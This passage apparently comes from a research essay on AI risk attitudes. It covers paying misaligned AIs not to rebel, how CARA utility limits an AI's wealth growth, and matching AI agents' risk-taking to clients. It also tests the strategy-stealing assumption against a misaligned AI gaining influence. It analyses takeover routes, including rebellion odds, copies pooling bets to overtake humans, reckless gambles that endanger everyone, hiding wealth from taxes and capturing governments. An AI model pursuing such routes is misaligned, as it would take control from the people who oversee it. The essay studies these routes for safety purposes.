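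A cautious AI might also wait. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 is certain of a salary worth $800 in total. Its utility is already 0.9997, so it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. Some critics would prefer reckless AIs that rebel early and fail, since a failed attempt would be a much clearer warning than a confession in exchange for money. But an AI won't try without some real chance of success, so people would have to accept that chance. Delay is valuable if people use the time well, for example by paying the AI to help with safety research.

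That research is hard to check, and buyers can only reward quality they can recognize. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the work. A five-year wait raises the price in the main example from $394 to about $633 if the AI still thinks it is 51% likely to be paid, and convincing it of that may be harder than finding the money.

### What a CARA agent accumulates

An agent that refuses most gambles also gives up most of the growth that investors get from taking risks. At wealth w, a CARA agent's relative risk aversion is αw. The best stake for an investor with relative risk aversion η is (μ − r)/(ησ²) of wealth, so the amount that a CARA agent puts in a risky asset is

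w · (μ − r)/(αwσ²) = (μ − r)/(ασ²).

The dollar amount the agent invests doesn't depend on its wealth. If a stock returns five percentage points more than the safe asset with a volatility of 20%, an agent with α = 0.01 holds 0.05/(0.01 × 0.04) = $125 of the stock. For an agent with $100, that is 125% of its wealth, which is the full Kelly stake. For an agent with $1 million, it is 0.0125%.

Suppose the safe asset pays nothing. The $125 in stock then earns $6.25 a year on average. Over a century, an AI turns $1,000 into about $1,625, while a Kelly investor typically turns the same amount into about $22,800. The AI's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 7%. If both start with $1 million, the AI's gain is still only about $625 and its share falls to 4%. In both cases, its growth rate falls toward the safe rate as it gets richer.

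This would be a serious drawback for most investors, but Forethought counts it as a safety benefit, because an AI so reluctant to buy risky assets would find it "all but impossible" to grow its wealth and gradually take over. That holds for growth from risky investments, but an AI could also get rich by earning wages, taking riskless profits or saving at the safe rate while people spend. An AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year, as in Forethought's example, would rather spend its money than save it at 2% interest, but a very patient CARA agent might save nearly all of it.

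A million copies of the agent hold $125 million of the stock in total if each cares only about its own money, but only $125 if they care equally about one another's money. With α = 0.000001, which Forethought also considers safe enough, a single agent holds $1.25 million.

### An AI's own money and its client's

The case for CARA concerns money that an AI can spend as it likes. An AI that treated a client's savings the same way would manage them terribly, putting only $125 of a $1 million pension fund in stocks. Forethought argues that developers can avoid this by choosing the right pay for the AI. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money and design salaries and bonuses to encourage this.

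The simplest method is a small commission. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 receives one cent for every $1,000 it earns for its client. If a gamble has an even chance of earning the client $1 million or nothing, the AI has an even chance of receiving $10 or nothing, which it values at $4.88. It would receive the same commission on a certain gain of about $488,000, so it is almost risk-neutral with the client's money. The AI can also receive a fixed wage for cooperating, because a fixed sum doesn't change a CARA agent's choices between gambles.

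Pay can also cancel the AI's risk aversion exactly. If X is the client's gain, the AI should receive

P = −(1/α) · ln(1 − βX),

where β is a constant that sets the scale. The AI's utility from this payment is 1 − e^(−αP) = βX, which rises in proportion to the client's gain. With β at 0.9 per million dollars, the AI gets $60 for earning half a million and $230 for earning a million. It is then indifferent between a certain half million for the client and an even chance of a million or nothing. The formula works only while βX stays below 1, because no payment can push the AI's utility past its limit.

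This second method is dangerous if the employer has misjudged the AI. An AI that was actually risk-neutral about its own money would give up a certain half million of the client's money for a 27% chance of a million, because the bonus for a million is nearly four times the bonus for half a million. The small commission would make the same AI exactly risk-neutral with the client's money, so the commission is safer when nobody is sure of the AI's attitude to risk.

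Employers could use similar schemes to produce other attitudes. For instance, a small commission on the logarithm of the client's wealth would make the AI follow Kelly's rule closely. Grady and colleagues built the same incentive into KellyBench's score. A developer who used that score to train an AI for investment work would teach it to treat every client as having η = 1.

### Choosing for people who differ or have not said

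A 2024 report from Rethink Priorities examined which risk attitudes AI agents should have when they act for other people. Mikaelson and colleagues cite it for the view that an agent serves its users best when its attitude to risk suits their goals, and is misaligned if it is too bold or too cautious for them. Existing models can make either error. The table shows certainty equivalents for the same 20-token gamble with different recipients.

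| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious on behalf of a human. Most people are risk-averse, but the stakes were too small to call for much caution. When the researchers told the models that each token was worth $10 to the person, Claude Opus 5 began choosing a sure payment over a gamble worth $100 on average once the payment reached about $79. Someone with η = 2 and $100,000 in savings would value that gamble at $99.90. With the same η, they would value it at $79 only if they had about $380 in savings. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed risk-neutral, which is close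 to right for most people when $200 is at stake but would be badly wrong if their life savings were at stake.

An AI needs to know how much its client owns and how the client feels about risk. Both are easier to find out for one person than to guess for a population. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave models descriptions of different people and found that the models matched each person's attitude reasonably well in simple cases but less well in complex ones. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training changes a model's risk preferences more reliably than instructions do, so a client who only asks for caution may not get it consistently.

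If clients haven't stated their attitude to risk, the AI can start from what is typical of investors. The evidence already discussed suggests that most are at least as cautious as a Kelly investor. Thorp found that most of the gamblers and investors he knew preferred about half the Kelly stake, which corresponds to an η of about 2, and Samuelson thought the same η fitted Wall Street. Haghani and White's guess about affluent people implies an η of 1 or more. These are impressions, mostly of people who think about money professionally. Holt and Laury's finding that caution rises with the stakes suggests that no single η describes even one person well.

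An AI that is unsure of its client's η should lean toward caution. For an investor with relative risk aversion η who keeps a fraction f of wealth in stocks, the portfolio is as good as a certain growth rate of

r + f(μ − r) − ½ησ²f².

This example uses the stock from before and a client who is equally likely to have η = 1 or η = 2. The table shows how much better each portfolio is than the safe asset, in percentage points of certain growth a year.

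| Share in stocks | If η = 1 | If η = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (best for η = 2) | 2.34 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 83.3% | 2.78 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 125% (Kelly) | 3.13 | 0 | 1.56 |

Giving the bold client the cautious portfolio loses the equivalent of 0.78 percentage points of certain growth. The opposite mistake loses twice as much and leaves the cautious client no better off than with no stocks at all. The best compromise is the portfolio for η = 1.5, the average of the two possible values. It holds less stock than the average of the two ideal portfolios, which is about 94% stock. This calculation assumes that a percentage point of certain growth matters equally in both cases, which a client could reasonably dispute. The AI can avoid much of the problem by asking the client.

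If an AI knows that its clients' risk attitudes differ and manages their accounts separately, it doesn't need to compromise between them. With $100,000 from each of two people, it can put $125,000 in stocks for the one with η = 1 and $62,500 for the one with η = 2. It can't do this when they must share the results equally, as when it decides how much of a common endowment to risk. The client with η = 1 would then lose some growth at any stake below 125%, and the client with η = 2 would bear unwanted risk at any stake above 62.5%. An AI acting for a whole country would face many decisions like this, and finding out what each citizen wants wouldn't settle them.

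## Whether aligned AI can match the accumulation of misaligned AI

If most people are more cautious than a Kelly investor, an AI that serves them well will usually grow their wealth more slowly than a misaligned AI could grow its own. This is a reason to doubt the hypothesis that people can match whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence. Christiano called this hypothesis the strategy-stealing assumption, after the game theory term for using a strategy that the opponent could have used.

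Suppose misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the misaligned AIs and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups should do equally well on average, so people should keep 99% of the influence in expectation.

### The symmetry argument

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, players act at the same time and divide a fixed total. Suppose the game is symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap shares. If a minority with one hundredth of the players picks its actions by some rule, which may involve chance, the majority can form 99 groups of the same size and have each group apply that rule independently. The 100 groups are interchangeable, so each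 has an expected share of 1%.

The guarantee is weaker when the majority can't divide evenly into groups of the minority's size. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a majority of nearly two thirds may get only half of the total. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays $1, and the smaller group splits the money. If two players team up and pick different colors, their team will always beat the other three. The three lose least, 50 cents in all, if two of them pick one color and the third picks the other. Two of them can copy the partners, but the third has nobody to pair with. At 99 to 1, the majority divides evenly into groups of one, so no player is left over.

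Taylor's result is about the majority's expected share, averaged over the groups' random choices. It holds whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be, so with a common coin it holds whether the coin lands heads or tails. With private coins, players who take the same action can get different results, so the symmetry holds only on average over everyone's coin flips.

### Whether people could copy the strategy

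Real strategies depend on who uses them and where. An AI that owns a mine in Chile can gain resources by running it, but an AI without a mine can't copy that. Taylor therefore suggested that players copy the rival's method of turning its circumstances into a plan, but didn't think it was obvious how to identify that method in practice.

Copying is easier when the strategy is a set of bets. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor imagined that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and that people can't agree which. If 60% of the solar panels people buy absorb green light, an AI whose user has no opinion can spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. The user will then produce the same percentage of the world's energy whichever color the sun turns. The AI can do this without knowing the odds, but it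 must know what others are buying, which a misaligned AI might hide.

Wei Dai similarly objected to the strategy-stealing assumption on the grounds that an aligned AI might not be able to observe or understand a misaligned AI's long-term plan. Christiano replied that it wouldn't have to, because it could find a plan using the same procedure the misaligned AI had used. This reply works well for Kelly's rule, since anyone who knows the odds can calculate the stake.

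Wei Dai also worried that an AI that defers to its users would inherit their mistakes. Christiano answered that users could give a broad instruction, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". But this instruction leaves open how much risk to take. An AI could follow it by maximizing expected influence, maximizing typical growth or protecting the user's share, and these aims require different bet sizes on the 60/40 coin.

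Copying also requires investments that can absorb enough money. If the best investment can absorb only 1% of the world's money, a misaligned AI with 1% could put everything into it, but people couldn't do the same with their 99%. They would have to compete with the AI to invest in it at all.

### Whether cautious people would want to copy it

Suppose people start with $99 and a misaligned AI starts with $1, and both bet repeatedly at even money on the same 60/40 coin. Neither side spends any of its money, and the odds never change. If both sides stake 20% of their money on each toss, each toss multiplies both fortunes by the same factor, so people always hold 99% of the total.

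Now suppose the people have η = 2 and stake 10.1%, which is best for them if they care only about amounts. The AI still stakes 20%.

| Tosses | People's typical wealth | People's typical share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99 | 99% |
| 100 | $450 | 98.4% |
| 500 | $192,000 | 89% |
| 1,000 | $374 million | 40% |
| 2,000 | $1.4 quadrillion | 0.5% |

The AI typically overtakes the people after about 920 tosses, but the outcome still depends heavily on luck. After 1,000 tosses, the people have a 21% chance of holding more than 90% of the total and a 29% chance of holding less than 10%. Their expected share is about 46%.

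Caution isn't a mistake for people who care only about how much they own. They typically become millions of times richer and avoid the larger losses that a 20% stake would have caused in an unlucky run. But if they also wanted to keep control of the future, they have typically lost it by being cautious.

The coin is an unusually good bet, so the change would be slower in ordinary markets. In the earlier example, where a stock returns five percentage points more than the safe asset, the wealth of an AI that invests the Kelly amount grows only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than that of people with η = 2. Starting from a 1% share, the AI would typically need almost 600 years to catch up. A much faster economy, with many more opportunities to reinvest each year, would shorten that time.

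An AI that stakes everything on every toss has a 64% chance of losing everything within two tosses. To overtake people who stake 10.1%, it needs eight wins in a row, a 1.7% chance. Against people who stake 20%, it needs nine, a 1.0% chance. Hardly any strategy could do better against them, because the chance of growing 99 times as much as a Kelly investor is at most 1 in 99. The AI would also have to stop betting everything once it was ahead.

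By comparison, the AI that steadily stakes 20% has about a 54% chance of being richer than the cautious people after 1,000 tosses. So when everyone bets on the same coin, this growth-maximizing AI is far more likely to end up in control than the reckless gambler.

The people could copy the reckless gambler too and keep their 99% until the first tails, which would leave both sides with nothing.

### What an expected 99% is worth

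If people match the AI's stake on the same coin, they are certain to keep their 99% share. In other contests, an all-or-nothing gamble could give them the same expected share. Suppose 100 equally capable groups, 99 of them human, race to develop a technology that lets the winner control nearly everything. Humans then have a 99% chance of controlling nearly everything and a 1% chance of controlling almost nothing.

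Suppose that winning gives the humans the whole total and losing leaves them with 0.1% of it. The race is then worth as much to them as a guaranteed 99% share if they are risk-neutral in share, 93% if they value share logarithmically, and only 9% if their relative risk aversion in share is 2, because they then put so much weight on the worst outcome. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* reports that most people are at least moderately risk-averse, though attitudes vary considerably. Attitudes to money may not carry over to shares of the whole future, so nobody knows which of these figures is closest.

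The race also creates a problem among the humans, because 98 or 99 of their groups will lose. A person in a losing group benefits from a human victory only if the winners share what they win. The groups would do better to agree to share before the race, while each still thinks it might lose.

### Reckless agents and risks to everyone

A reckless AI can also endanger people who have refused to gamble. Christiano lists recklessness as one of eleven exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption. Some ways of gaining influence increase the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everyone's resources, and an agent willing to take that risk has an advantage over those who are not.

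An agent with a small share has more reason to take such risks. Suppose a project would double an AI's share of the future from 1% to 2%, but might destroy everything. If the AI is risk-neutral in its share of today's total resources, it will go ahead if the chance of destruction is below 50%. People who already own 99% could gain at most one percentage point from any project, so they would accept no more than a 1% chance of destruction.

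The people can't protect themselves by copying. If each of the 100 groups runs a project with an independent 5% chance of destroying everything, the chance that anything survives is 0.6%. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed total.

Christiano thought this exception was probably minor because he considered human extinction far harder to cause by accident than on purpose. This is a reason to worry about deliberate attacks first, but it doesn't put a limit on the risk of accidents. It also covers only extinction, and an AI that gambled with borrowed money or a shared power grid could impose large losses on others without killing anyone. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* adds that when a reckless AI causes harm, there may be no agent to hold accountable.

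Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AIs to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, and considered the problem similar to recklessness.

In a comment on the same post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the exceptions into three groups. First, influence may be easier to gather for some goals than for others, for instance because developers can more easily build AIs for goals that are easy to check. Second, the contest may not be zero-sum. Finnveden's examples are threats to destroy value and small groups that contribute less than their share to preventing extinction. Third, people want things besides long-term influence, such as staying alive and sane. Recklessness belongs in the second group. The people who lost most of their share by staking 10.1% fit better in the third, since their rival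 endangered nobody and they could have copied its strategy at any time.

### How private bets change the contest

Suppose the people's $99 is spread evenly over a billion individuals, each with a private 60/40 coin. Each person still stakes 10.1% and never shares winnings, while the AI stakes 20% on its own coin. The people's combined wealth grows by close to its expected 2.02% a toss, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out across so many coins. The AI's wealth typically grows by 2.03%. After 1,000 tosses, the people typically still hold 98.9% of the total, compared with 40% when they all bet on the same coin.

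But that total is very unequally distributed. Average wealth ends up about 130 times what the typical person has, so a small minority owns most of the people's wealth. Those lucky few may or may not use it for the rest of humanity.

The AI does much better if it can run 1,000 copies that share a goal and bet on independent coins. As in the earlier examples, the copies can pool their money and stake nearly all of it, and the pool then typically grows by about 20% a toss. If the people keep betting separately, the AI's 1% overtakes their 99% in about 28 tosses. This is the most dangerous of these cases. The AI gains its advantage because its copies are more willing to pool their money than people are, so it doesn't need an unusual attitude to risk.

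If the people pooled their winnings too, even those with η = 2 would stake nearly everything, because the pool would have almost no chance of a large loss. Both sides' wealth would then grow by about 20% per toss, so their shares would barely change.

### What a cautious majority could do

People who want to keep their share don't have to give up all their caution. They could put 10% of their money in a separate fund that always makes the Kelly bet, and manage the rest as they like. The fund starts with $9.90 against the AI's $1. If the AI also stakes 20% on the common coin, this ratio never changes, so the people's share never falls below about 91%.

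The fund costs people with η = 2 the equivalent of at most 10% of their wealth, however long the game lasts. The other 90% of their money follows the cautious plan, so in every possible history they have at least 90% of what that plan alone would have given them. If the AI stakes some other amount, the fund no longer guarantees a minimum share, but the chance that the AI ever becomes as rich as the fund is at most about one in ten.

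Christiano similarly argued that people who care less about the long term may give misaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but that the contest over the remaining long-term resources is otherwise unchanged. Setting up the fund likewise turns a disadvantage that would grow with every toss into a fixed one. Wei Dai thought Christiano's answer too glib, since even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

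The hard part is leaving the fund alone. After 1,000 tosses, it typically makes up about 94% of the people's wealth. With that much in the fund, they would be taking much more risk than they like and would be tempted to move money into safer investments.

Insurance can give people some of the advantage that an AI's copies have. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu, 1996) shows that an economy can handle risk efficiently if mutual insurance pools individual risks and tradable securities spread collective ones. But pooling doesn't help people who have all bet on the same coin. Even when people bet separately, someone who keeps only a billionth of their own winnings has little reason to choose good bets, so the pool needs a way to check what its members do. AI copies that want only the group to succeed don't have this problem.

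Cautious people could also pay a bolder AI to bear some of their risk. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) studied insurers that trade risks with one another as if risk were a commodity. He found that a market in which everyone takes the price as given will not generally reach a Pareto-optimal result, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that the insurers must negotiate to reach one. Borch and the economist Robert Wilson developed a theory in which an efficient division of a shared risk keeps the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities the same in every outcome. The less risk-averse party therefore gets a larger share when things go well and a smaller one when they go badly.

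Suppose the world's wealth of $100 will either double or halve over the next decade with equal chance, and nobody can avoid this risk. People with η = 2 own $99, and an AI with logarithmic utility owns $1. Before the decade begins, they trade claims on the two outcomes at whatever price balances supply and demand. Because they can trade a claim on each outcome, the resulting division of wealth is efficient.

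| | AI's share without trade | AI's share with trade |
|---|---|---|
| After a good decade | 1% | 2.4% |
| After a bad decade | 1% | 0.6% |

After one good decade and one bad one, the AI's share has risen to about 1.5%. People give up about $15 after a good decade for each extra dollar after a bad one, because they need money much more in bad times. The AI gains the equivalent of 24% of its wealth from the first decade's trade, while the people gain about 0.005% of theirs. A small trader can buy and sell a lot relative to its wealth without moving the price much, so it captures most of the benefit. The people could keep more of that benefit by negotiating as a single party.

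The AI's small holdings also limit how much insurance it can provide. After a bad decade it would own 50 cents, and the people would have lost $49.50. An AI that was risk-neutral in resources would insure them for the whole 50 cents. It would then hold 4.6% of the total after a good decade and nothing after a bad one.

Longer agreements are harder to design. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) studies a contract between two investors in a risky venture that could end at any time. How they divide the final output depends on how output has changed along the way, and even this simple model yields only an approximate solution. Disagreement about the odds also complicates contracts. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected Wilson's main result on syndicates, his term for groups that share risks. They found that linear contracts,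 in which each member's payment changes at a constant rate with the total, are sufficient but not necessary for people with different beliefs to form a syndicate. The efficient contract in the example isn't linear, because the AI's wealth rises with the square of the people's.

People might also offer the AI resources to give up gambles that endanger them, though a risk-neutral AI could want more than half the universe in return. Forethought warns that an AI given that much might soon be able to seize even more.

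A tax could offset the faster growth of a bolder investor. In the common coin example, transferring about 0.5% of the AI's wealth to the people at every toss would typically keep shares at 99 to 1. In the stock market example, a tax of about 0.8% a year would be enough. The government would need to know what the AI owned, and the AI would have a strong incentive to hide its wealth or influence the people who set the rate. If the government taxed all fast-growing fortunes because it couldn't tell which AIs were misaligned, it would also discourage people from setting up their own growth funds.

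A legal limit on how much any one owner can hold would cap what an all-in gambler could win. Even an AI that is risk-neutral in resources would then have reason to be careful if enough bets remained, as it does when the reachable universe is finite. But a government strong enough to enforce the limit against powerful AIs could also abuse its power, and a misaligned AI might try to take control of the government.

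Fines would do little to prevent the worst accidents. An AI with $1 can't compensate people who have lost $99, and a penalty would do little to deter an AI that already expects to lose everything. The law would have to stop dangerous projects before they began. That would require inspecting what powerful AIs were doing and delaying some safe and useful projects.
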